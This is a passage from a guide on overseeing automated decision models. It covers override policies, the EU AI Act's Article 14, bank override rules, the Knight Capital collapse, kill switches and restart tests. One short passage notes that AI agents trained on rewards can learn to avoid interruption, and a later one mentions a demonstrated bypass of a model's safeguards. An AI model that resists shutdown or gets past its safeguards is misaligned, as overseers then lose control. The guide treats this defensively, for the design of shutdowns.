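Suppose that after a bad week, an overseer puts the chance that the model is broken at 40% when it is really 20%. If the approval requirement adds a burden of 1 to stepping in, it exactly corrects the overreaction, and the overseer steps in at the right point. A calm overseer facing the same burden will wait too long. At a burden of 4, neither will step in, even when certain that the model is broken.

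Fear of blame adds to this effect. If the overseer already fears blame for a needless override enough to treat F as 4, an approval burden of only 1 raises the threshold to 5/8, or 63%. A company that punishes mistaken overrides should therefore make approval easy, while one where people override freely can make it harder.

The difficulty of overriding can also depend on the grounds. A handler with a police report should need only to attach it, while a manager who wants to suspend the model because of its results should have to convince someone. This improves on Lohmann's fixed cost of overriding, which is the same whether the reason is good or bad. But requiring a written reason may not be enough to deter anyone. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason, but two words were enough, and they overrode most of the recommendations for leniency.

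Delay is a worse problem because it harms customers. If the insurer decides 500 claims a day and approval to stop a broken model takes two days, the model makes about 40 avoidable mistakes in the meantime. For urgent problems, the overseer should be able to stop the model first and justify the decision afterwards.

### Letting people adjust a forecast slightly

Letting people override a model within a set limit can also make them more willing to keep it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the follow-up to their experiments on people who abandon models. Before making 20 forecasts for a bonus, participants learned the model's average error and chose whether to use its forecasts or their own. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could alter them within limits.

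| Study | Participants | Chose the model if they could not change it | If they could adjust every forecast by a limited amount | If they could overrule ten of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students' percentile in a mathematics test | 288 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2: US states' rank by airline passengers | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3: same task as study 1 | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | Not tested |

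People who could adjust a model's forecast by only two percentiles were almost as willing to use the model as people who could adjust it by ten. Both groups changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to, by an average of five percentiles when the limit was ten and 1.3 when it was two.

Limiting the size of changes worked better than limiting their number. In the airline study, participants who could overrule ten forecasts made larger changes and were no more accurate than the group that had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use the model at all.

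The fourth study, with 818 participants, is the most relevant to an overseer when a system has been performing badly. Participants used an assigned method for the first ten forecasts, learned how far off those forecasts had been, and then chose a method for the next ten. People who had to use the model unchanged became less satisfied and less confident after seeing its errors, but those who could adjust it did not, on average. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to rely on it completely, compared with 12% of the others.

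Allowing limited adjustments helped because people kept using the model, while the adjustments themselves added little or nothing. In the second round, people who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average and people who used the model alone by 18.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who relied on their own judgment were off by 24.5.

But these participants had no private information. When someone does know a decisive fact that the model lacks, as in the broken-leg case, a change of two percentiles is too small to help. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts' large adjustments reduced errors and their small ones were unnecessary. A policy can accommodate both findings by letting people make small changes without explanation and larger ones only on listed grounds.

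The insurer's model approves or refuses claims rather than producing a forecast that a handler could adjust. If it scores each claim from 0 to 100 and approves those above 50, the insurer could let handlers move the score by two points. That would change only borderline decisions, where the model is least certain. Nobody has shown that this makes people as willing to use a model as the adjustable forecasts did, so the insurer should treat it as an experiment.

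### Scope, time limits and records

An override should cover only the cases its ground applies to. If a data feed has lost the repair estimates for vans, the insurer has no reason to override the model's decisions on cars. When the ground is uncertain, the overseer can override a random half of the affected claims. That halves both F and M, so the threshold stays the same, but it also halves the most the insurer can lose by being wrong. The insurer can then use the other half to see how the model would have done on the overridden claims.

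Every override also needs an end date. Without one, a temporary measure can become normal practice, because continuing it takes no effort and ending it requires somebody to take responsibility. The time limit should depend on the reason for the override. An override for a hailstorm might last until the insurer has settled the storm's claims, and one for a faulty feed should last until somebody has fixed the feed. If the time limit expires before then, the named decision-maker should have to renew the override with fresh evidence. For a suspension based on poor results alone, that evidence should include how the model has performed in the background since it was suspended.

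Before the outcome is known, the overseer should record the model's decision, their own decision, the reason and the evidence for it, and what they expect to happen. People who write down their reasons afterwards can easily convince themselves that they foresaw the result. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a blog by the credit-scoring company, recommends giving each override a reason code and eliminating vague codes such as "miscellaneous". With specific codes, the insurer can learn that overrides usually help when they are based on police reports but not when they are based on a customer's manner on the telephone.

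The review should check whether the ground for the override was true and whether overrides on that ground have helped on average, since a single outcome is weak evidence. It should also look for cases where somebody should have intervened but nobody did, because a list of overrides leaves these out.

### Screening overrides with a second model

Experience at Zalando suggests that a company with many past overrides can train a second model to predict which new ones will help. Zalando's advance ranking separated the more useful price overrides from the less useful ones.

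Suppose handlers propose 1,000 reversals, of which 400 would correct a mistake and 600 would create one. Accepting them all would add a net 200 mistakes. If a second model approves 70% of the good reversals and 30% of the bad ones, the insurer accepts 280 good and 180 bad, and makes 100 fewer mistakes than if it had accepted none.

The second model may also lack the information that justifies an override. Suppose 100 of the 400 good reversals depend on documents that neither model has processed, and the second model rejects all of them. It then lets through 210 good reversals and 180 bad ones, so most of the benefit disappears, leaving only 30 fewer mistakes. If those 100 bypass the screen instead, the benefit rises to 130 fewer mistakes. The second model should therefore screen overrides that depend on judgement, while a person checks the documents for the rest.

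The two models also need separate sources of data. If both use the same faulty feed, the second will confirm the first one's mistakes and reject corrections from people who noticed them. OCC (2011) made a related point in its guidance for American banks. A model's agreement with a benchmark is evidence for the model, but a bank should not take too much comfort from it, and disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the model is wrong.

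Training the second model requires knowing what would have happened without each override. Randomly blocking some overrides provides that information. Without it, the model may learn only which overrides managers used to approve.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Some overseers will soon have a legal right to the tools for an override. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

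- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

As an extra check on systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it would be disproportionate.

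Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the uses with the December 2027 date include employment, education and credit assessment. For insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, so a model that handles car claims is probably not covered.

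Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage a private company from redesigning a system that needs it, since a significant redesign would bring the system under the Act.

Article 14 leaves most of an override policy to the company. It does not list acceptable grounds, limit how long an override may last or require a record of the model's output. But a total ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with it, because somebody must be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation". A company that restricts its handlers to listed grounds should give a named person the power to act outside the list.

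*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers, because a system's design and the setting where people use it both contribute to automation bias. A provider can warn a bank's staff about over-reliance, but it can't stop the bank from giving them only 30 seconds to review each application.

### Green's objection to human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of which were laws or proposed laws. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

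Green argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as useless. Instead of having to defend a faulty algorithm, an agency can point to the employee who checks its output. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the employee.

Green would require a government agency to justify its algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The agency would publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. It should not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human checking. Green does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide without a human.

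One reply to Green is that people oversee an algorithm better when they have information it lacks, as the staff in Allegheny County and the car-parts buyers did. Green's conclusion is too sweeping for such cases, though it is strongest where overseers have only the information the algorithm uses. A law should therefore require an account of what extra information the overseer will have, which Article 14 doesn't.

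Article 14 covers monitoring a system and stopping it, as well as the kind of oversight Green discusses, which is a person's judgement about a specific prediction or decision. Noticing that a whole system has failed is a different task from catching one wrong output, but the evidence on it is no more encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, few participants remarked on the AI's decline without being asked.

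Green's remedy can also do harm. If an algorithm would make better decisions than the officials it advises, as it would have for most of the bail judges, people suffer from the officials' mistakes while the agency waits for approval. An agency could reduce this harm by first running a small trial to measure whether oversight helps, but Green's rule seems to require approval even for that.

Green's demand for evidence still holds despite these replies. A company can meet it without a public vote by planting known errors among its cases and counting how many the overseers catch, or by blocking a random share of their overrides and comparing results with and without them. If the overseers catch few of the errors and their overrides make results worse, the company shouldn't count the overseers as a safeguard.

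### How bank supervisors treat overrides

Banks have long had to manage overrides, because a loan officer often knows something about a borrower that a credit model leaves out. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS 2022) publishes the international standard for banks that use their own credit models to calculate how much capital they need. When such a bank combines a model with human judgement, the judgement must take into account "all relevant and material information not considered by the model", which is also Meehl's ground for overriding a model.

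The bank must also have written guidance on how to combine the two, identify who approves overrides, and track the performance of overridden ratings separately. The standard covers staff who alter the model's inputs or leave out variables, as well as those who change its output. Otherwise, an officer could raise a borrower's stated income, get the rating they wanted and present it as the model's. For loans to companies, governments and other banks, whoever assigns or approves the rating must not benefit directly from the loan.

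EU law is similar. The European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes a rule that requires banks to document when human judgement may override a model and who is responsible for approving overrides. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) goes further by requiring limits on the frequency and size of overrides. Its rules also prohibit banks from ignoring an approved model's outputs because they fall short of "commercial expectations".

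American guidance used to discuss overrides directly. Guidance from 2011 told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and analyse their results. It treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved a model's performance, as a sign that the model needed revision. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it had withdrawn that guidance, along with 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

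The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC issued jointly with two other regulators, does not mention overrides. Under the guidance, a model that no longer performs as expected may need "overlays" (adjustments to its output) or redevelopment. The guidance also recommends having objective experts challenge models and giving them enough independence and standing to get changes made. It is not binding, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. The international standard and the withdrawn text give American banks more detailed rules for overrides.

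The older guidance on high override rates holds only when the overrides improve results, because the model is then probably missing something that its designers should add. If the overrides make results worse, the model may be fine, and people's power to override it should be restricted. The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of their tool's suggestions and reduced profit overall, but a supervisor who looked only at the override rate would have told the company to rebuild the tool.

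Judging overrides by tracking their results separately is hard. Suppose a bank's officers approve 50 loans that the model would have refused, and the model predicted that 12% of them would default. Four borrowers default instead of the expected six. The officers may have chosen well, but there is a 27% chance of four or fewer defaults even if the model's prediction was exactly right. The bank also can't use this method to check whether officers were right to refuse applicants the model would have accepted, because those applicants never get a loan to repay.

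### A sample policy for the claims model

The policy below is for the insurer's claims model and uses the 20% intervention threshold. The insurer should adjust the other numbers to suit its claim volume and staff.

1. A claims handler may reverse a decision if a document that the model did not receive settles the claim. The handler attaches the document.
2. A handler may also move the model's score by up to two points out of 100 without giving a reason.
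3. The claims manager may suspend the model for some or all claims if a check confirms a serious fault in its data or code, if the law or repair prices have changed in a way that the model does not reflect, or if audits put the probability that it is broken above 20%.
4. Poor results that do not meet the 20% test are a reason to check the inputs and audit more claims. They are not a reason to suspend the model. Neither is a complaint that it approves too many claims or too few.
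5. Anyone on duty who suspects a fault may pause the model for up to four hours. The claims manager or a named deputy must end the pause or turn it into a suspension within that time. The company will not penalise anyone for a pause made in good faith.
6. A suspension lasts no more than 14 days. The chief risk officer, who did not build the model, may renew it on fresh evidence. If the ground was a confirmed fault, the model stays off until somebody has fixed and tested it.
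7. In an emergency that this policy does not foresee, the chief risk officer may override the model on any ground for up to 48 hours, and must explain the decision in writing.
8. Before an override takes effect, the person making it records the model's decision, their own decision, the reason code, the evidence and the result they expect. In an emergency pause, they may do this within an hour afterwards. The model keeps running in the background during any suspension unless this is unsafe.
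9. A computer blocks one in ten of the changes made under rule 2, chosen at random. It never blocks a change that rests on a document.
10. Each month, an analyst from outside the claims department compares overridden decisions with the model's, and looks for faults that nobody acted on. If a common ground improves decisions, the model's designers try to add the missing fact to the model. If a ground makes decisions worse, the chief risk officer removes it from the policy.
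11. The chief risk officer reviews the whole policy every six months. Nobody may loosen or tighten it during a suspension.

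## Building and testing ways to stop, fall back and restart

A claims manager with the authority to suspend a model still needs a working way to do it. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lacked one on 1 August 2012. That morning its software began buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered, and its staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

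### How Knight's repair made the fault worse

The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its eight servers still held the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that switched Power Peg off once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no marker on orders, called a flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

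On the day, flagged orders set off Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending orders because it had no counter to stop it. From about 8:01 am, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that named the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

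Knight's technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. In all, 212 customer orders led to four million trades. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so it left the system connected while making a change that spread the fault.

By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Those positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second and a $200 million limit in less than a minute and a half. If either limit had automatically blocked further orders, Knight would have avoided nearly all of the loss. It already had such automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

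### Six escape routes

Knight's staff searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. An escape route is a prepared way to stop, limit, replace or reverse what a pipeline is doing, so that the overseer can contain the damage before looking for the cause. The table lists six, from mildest to most severe.

| Escape route | What it needs in advance | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
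| Block one action | A limit that software checks before each action | Some good actions wait | Many small actions pass one at a time |
| Cap size or rate | A known normal range and a running total | Slow service in a genuine surge | Harm continues below the cap |
| Return to the previous version | A saved copy that works, and ways to undo later actions | Recent improvements | The old version no longer fits the rest of the system |
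| Switch to a simpler rule | A rule tested on recent cases | More mistakes than a sound model | The rule uses the same faulty data |
| Hand over to people | Trained staff with access and enough time | Slow, expensive decisions | A backlog builds up, or staff are out of practice |
| Stop everything | A switch outside the pipeline and a plan for unfinished work | All of the service | Open positions and half-finished jobs remain |

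*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar range of measures for AI agents, from slowing or pausing them to isolating and finally terminating them. An overseer should use the mildest measure that will contain the fault, but shouldn't work through them one by one in an emergency. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so the right choice was to disconnect the system at once.

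### Limits on single actions and on totals

The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A hard block rejects any order above a limit, and traders must not be able to get round it, for example by splitting the order. A soft block has a lower limit and warns the trader, who should have to take a deliberate step to continue, such as re-entering the order. The insurer could put a soft block on claims payments above $20,000 and a hard block on those above $50,000.

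Each of Knight's orders could have passed such checks, because the problem was how many there were. ESMA therefore expects firms to compare the running total of small orders with the size of the original order, which would catch a program stuck in a loop. One part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the software sending the orders.

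A cap on the total is useful even when nobody knows what might go wrong. If the insurer normally pays out $1 million a day and caps payments at $1.5 million, no fault can cost it more than $1.5 million in a day. But if a fault only sends payments to the wrong people, the total would stay below the cap indefinitely.

### Returning to an earlier version

Knight's technicians tried to return to an earlier version by removing the new code. They restored the old code but not the conditions in which it had been safe, because incoming orders now used the old flag for something else. A saved version should therefore include the settings and data formats that the code depends on. Staff can also test a repair on a copy of the system before applying it to the live one. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that tests every countermeasure this way, to avoid mistakes such as cutting off a server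 that the whole network needs.

Restoring the software does not undo what it has already done. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a rollback as a return to a saved checkpoint, plus a compensating action for each outside effect since then. If the insurer restores Monday's version on Wednesday, it also has to recall the wrong payments and correct the letters it sent on Tuesday. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes naming a compensating action for every tool with a reversible effect, so that an automatic breaker can reverse the effect without waiting for a person.

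The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* can act alone only when its action is reversible, such as isolating an email, and it must supply a script for undoing the action. This rule is sensible, but a reversible action can still do harm. For example, an employee who gets an isolated email back a day late may have missed a deadline.

Some actions have no compensating action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. How much a user can undo also depends on the setup around the model, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents. For example, an insurer has all day to cancel payments that a model queues for the evening, but not if the same model is connected to instant payments.

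### Simpler rules and manual work

A less accurate fallback raises the intervention threshold. A fixed rule that gets 8% of claims wrong adds three mistakes per hundred if the model is sound and prevents two if it is broken, so switching to the rule reduces expected mistakes only if the probability that the model is broken is above 60%. For claims handlers who get 6% wrong, the threshold is 20%. Like a model that screens overrides, the rule also needs data separate from the claims model's, or a blank repair estimate will cause errors in both.

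Handlers make fewer mistakes but take longer. At 15 minutes a claim, 500 claims a day would need 125 hours of work, or about 16 full-time handlers. If only six are available at short notice, they can decide 192 claims a day, and more than 3,000 will be waiting after ten working days. The insurer could combine the two fallbacks by using the fixed rule for the 300 simplest claims each day and giving the handlers the other 200.

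People also need to be able to take control. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) asks whether a new person could find out what state the system is in, get the necessary permissions, stop risky agents and restore service. It separately asks whether the system could continue safely, reduce its activity or wait while the person responsible is away. A company can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A deputy with every password the job requires, for instance, still can't prevent damage the pipeline does in the ten minutes before they log in.

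### Stopping everything

A stop button only helps if someone presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use, and he died ten days later. Stopping an escalator needlessly can also injure riders, so even with this simple device, people can do harm both by using it when they shouldn't and by failing to use it when they should.

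Many AI systems have no equivalent button. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reports from a public database of AI incidents, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where stopping would have been possible in principle, cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scores mostly lacked clear authority to intervene, while those involving vehicles, robots and AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because systems stopped before they do harm are less likely to appear in an incident database.

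Stopping can cause damage. An abrupt shutdown at a chemical plant may cause the leak that operators want to prevent, so they have to shut it down in a set order. A trading firm that stops sending orders still holds its positions. If the shares Knight had bought had fallen by 1% after its last order, and the ones it had sold short had risen by 1%, it would have lost another $66.5 million. Closing all its positions quickly would have moved prices against it, as Renaissance found in 2007. A stop plan for a fund should specify who closes the remaining positions, how fast, and which ones first.

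The insurer also needs a plan for unfinished work, because a stop might leave some customers with a letter approving their claim but no payment. If the pipeline records each completed step and gives every payment a unique number, staff can finish these cases by hand, and the restarted pipeline will not pay anyone twice.

AI agents pose an extra problem because they may work against the stop. Perez cites a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that a system that learns from rewards can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers build the stop outside the agent's reasoning. A company can do this by cancelling the agent's passwords or cutting its network access, which works whether or not the agent cooperates. It has to do so everywhere the agent runs, since stopping one copy may leave others active.

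### How reversibility changes the threshold

If the overseer can easily undo a stop, it makes sense to stop on weaker evidence. Suppose a needless stop costs an insurer F = 1 and leaving a broken model running costs it M = 4. The overseer should then stop the model when the probability that it is broken exceeds F/(F + M), or 20%. Now suppose the insurer builds a pause that keeps claims in order and lets the model resume within an hour. If this cuts F to 0.25, the threshold falls to 0.25/4.25, or about 6%.

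| Change | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The stop becomes easy to undo | 0.25 | 4 | 6% |
| The model's mistakes become easy to undo | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Both become easy to undo | 0.25 | 1 | 20% |
| The overseer stops only half of the model's work | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |

The third row shows that being able to undo a decision can also be a reason to wait. If the insurer can recall wrong payments for a week, a broken model does less harm, and the overseer has more time to collect evidence.

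An overseer who starts from a 2% chance that the model is broken would need to find at least five mistakes in an audit of 20 claims to justify an irreversible stop, but only three to justify a reversible pause. With the lower threshold, a single audit catches 32% of broken models instead of 4%, but it also interrupts 7.5% of sound ones instead of about 0.3%. M stays at 4 only if somebody uses the pause to look for the fault and can find it. If the model simply resumes after an hour, the pause prevents only that hour's mistakes.

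Scaling a model down, like overriding a random half of the claims, leaves the threshold at 20%. If the chance that the model is broken is 10%, the expected cost is 0.4 for leaving it running, 0.9 for stopping it and 0.65 for stopping half. At 30%, the costs are 1.2, 0.7 and 0.95. Stopping half always falls in between, so on expected cost alone the overseer should either leave the model running or stop it completely.

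One good reason to scale down is to survive further losses. If a fund's lenders would close it after another 20% loss, halving its holdings lets it withstand twice as large a fall in their prices. Another good reason is to keep learning from live operation. The insurer can usually learn as much by running the model in the background, but a fund can't learn from a simulation exactly how the market will respond to its orders, so it may be worth trading at a tenth of the usual size.

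### Circuit breakers and the rules for trading

A circuit breaker stops a pipeline automatically when a measurement passes a limit. It is the best option when a fault does harm faster than people can respond, but it can also trip on an unusual day when there is no fault. Suppose the insurer's daily payments average $1 million with a standard deviation of $100,000. If they follow a bell curve, a breaker set at $1.3 million will trip by chance about once in 740 days. A hailstorm will trip it too, and somebody will then need the authority to raise the limit.

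Trading has the most detailed rules on such devices. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers trading firms, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers exchanges and other trading venues.

| | US brokers | EU trading firms | EU trading venues |
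|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits | Limit the price, value, volume and number of orders; disable a strategy after a set number of repeats | Limit members' orders; halt or constrain trading when prices are volatile |
| Emergency stop | No specific kill switch | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Cancel a member's unexecuted orders in certain cases, such as erroneous duplicates |
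| Restart | No specific condition | A designated person re-enables the disabled strategy | Be able to resume within about two hours of a disruption |
| Regular checks | Yearly review, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly tests, including at twice the busiest volume of the past six months | Periodic tests of trading halts and recovery plans |

Although the American rule does not mention a kill switch, the SEC held that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, which summarises findings by the American brokerage industry's regulator, reports that some firms still set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds.

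The EU's kill switch only cancels orders that have not yet been filled. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders at any or all venues. This would have ended Knight's stream of orders but left it holding the shares it had already bought. The EU therefore also requires firms to plan how they will manage open positions and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

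EU firms must generate alerts within five seconds of a suspicious event. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $12 million every five seconds, so an alert can't replace an automatic limit. When a limit blocks an order that a firm still wants to send, the risk management department must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. These conditions allow overrides without letting a trader who is losing money remove the limit.

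ESMA's briefing adds that a firm that buys algorithms from a supplier should be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. ESMA (2026) notes that the briefing is not binding. The advice also suits companies outside finance. If the insurer rents its claims model, it should control the connection between the model and the payment system so that it can stop payments even if the supplier doesn't respond.

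The EU may also change its rules on volatility halts. PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* describes revised standards that ESMA sent to the European Commission for approval. They give venues more guidance on setting limits according to volatility, how easily a security trades and how many orders are waiting. A fixed 5% limit, for example, might rarely halt trading in a large company's shares but constantly interrupt it in a small company's.

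### Restarting

Rules usually cover stopping a system more fully than restarting it. Perez examined 40 sets of AI rules and policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified when operation could resume.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, which Anthropic considered too narrow to justify the order. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block that method. The evidence for restarting therefore addressed the reason for the stop, but it couldn't rule out other ways around the safeguards.

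The evidence needed to restart a model should depend on why the overseer stopped it. If there was a fault, somebody should reproduce it, show that the repaired version handles the same inputs correctly, and check that the repair has not broken anything else. A few days of good results are not enough, because the fault may appear only on rare inputs. If the overseer stopped the model only because of poor results, the evidence is the same as for renewing a suspension, namely how the model has performed while running in the background.

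Whoever made the repair should not decide alone whether it worked. In the insurer's case, the claims manager is also under pressure to restart the model, because the backlog grows every day it is off. The chief risk officer could approve the restart instead, after someone who did not work on the repair has tested it.

The test for restarting should usually be stricter than the test for stopping, because each switch has a cost. Staff have to move the work, tell customers and sort out unfinished cases. Let S be the cost of one switch. Stopping is worthwhile only if it saves more than S, and so is restarting, which gives two limits:

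stop if p > (F + S)/(F + M)

restart if p < (F − S)/(F + M).

With F = 1, M = 4 and S = 0.5, the overseer should stop the model when the probability that it is broken rises above 30% and restart it only when that probability falls below 10%. With a single limit of 20%, one mistake could repeatedly stop the model and a few correct decisions restart it. Getting from 30% to 10% takes 25 correct decisions in a row, or about 80 audited claims on average if the model is sound.

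A strict restart test can also keep a system stopped for too long. If the fallback is so poor that F is 4, the restart limit rises to 44%, and an overseer who waits for near certainty will do more harm than good. Making both the stop and the restart easy to undo helps here too, because it lowers S.

The insurer could restart with 5% of claims, then 25%, then all of them, but each stage has to include the kind of case that caused the trouble. Knight had installed its new code in stages over several days without finding the fault, because the orders that triggered it did not arrive until 1 August. The insurer should also release the backlog gradually. If it sends 3,000 waiting claims through the model in the first hour, a remaining fault could affect all of them before anyone audits one.

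### Drills that test the whole escape route

A kill switch or recovery plan that worked at first may fail later. The EU requires trading firms to test their recovery plans every year and check periodically that the right people can reach one another outside trading hours. ESMA also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after any change to its kill switch.

Testing at twice the past peak is a useful minimum, but some events bring far more requests than that. In the hypothetical blackout with 1,000 robotaxis, requests arrived 30 times as fast as usual. A drill should start from the load an event could cause, even if the company has never recorded one nearly as high.

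A good drill runs from the first sign of trouble to the completed stop. The organiser plants a fault without telling the people on duty, then times how long they take to notice it, decide what to do and do it. If they notice after two minutes but spend 30 looking for someone allowed to stop the system, a better alarm won't help much. The drill should also include a remedy that fails, because Swissair's crews had trained in a simulator where the first attempt cleared the smoke.

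Drills can themselves cause losses. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using made-up data. One of its trading desks was still using that data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then made some changes to that desk's system and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Less than ten months after the test, a different system sent erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for responding so narrowly to the 2011 loss.

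The EU requires firms to run their stress tests where they cannot affect live trading. That prevents accidents like Knight's, but a test copy may not have the same permissions, connections or staff as the live system. The insurer could test its fallback on a copy first, then switch a small share of real claims to the fallback on a quiet day, with someone ready to switch them back.

Handlers need practice at deciding claims without the model, because unused skills fade. If they decide 300 randomly chosen claims by hand each quarter, the insurer also learns how accurate and fast its fallback is. If they get 18 wrong, or 6%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 4% or 8%. The difference matters because at 8% the threshold is 60%, not 20%. The insurer should pool several quarters before relying on the figure, as long as the handlers' performance isn't changing.

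### Planted faults and sound models

The heart-sound trial was in effect a test with planted faults, and most participants failed it. A company needs to plant a fair number of faults to learn how reliably its own staff catch them, because an overseer who misses a quarter of all faults still has about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten.

Drills that contain only real faults reward people for always stopping the model. Half the exercises should therefore use the record of a sound model that has had bad luck, where the right response is to leave it running. Suppose the insurer tests its overseers on 20 exercises of each kind, trains them for a year on broken models only, and then tests them again.

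| | Broken models stopped | Sound models stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1.05 | 0 |
| After training | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.03 | −0.77 |

The training has made the overseers readier to intervene but no better at telling broken models from sound ones. Missed faults fall from six to two, so a manager who counted only those would call the training a success. But if 10 of 100 models are broken and a missed fault counts four times as much as a needless intervention (M = 4, F = 1), the weighted total of their errors rises from 39 to 58. If they never intervened, it would be 40.

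The exercises should also present evidence as it arrives in real work. An overseer who knows that a record comes from a drill, and that half the drills contain a fault, will look harder and be more suspicious than usual. The insurer can reduce this effect by mixing planted cases into ordinary audits at unpredictable times and removing them before they affect a customer.
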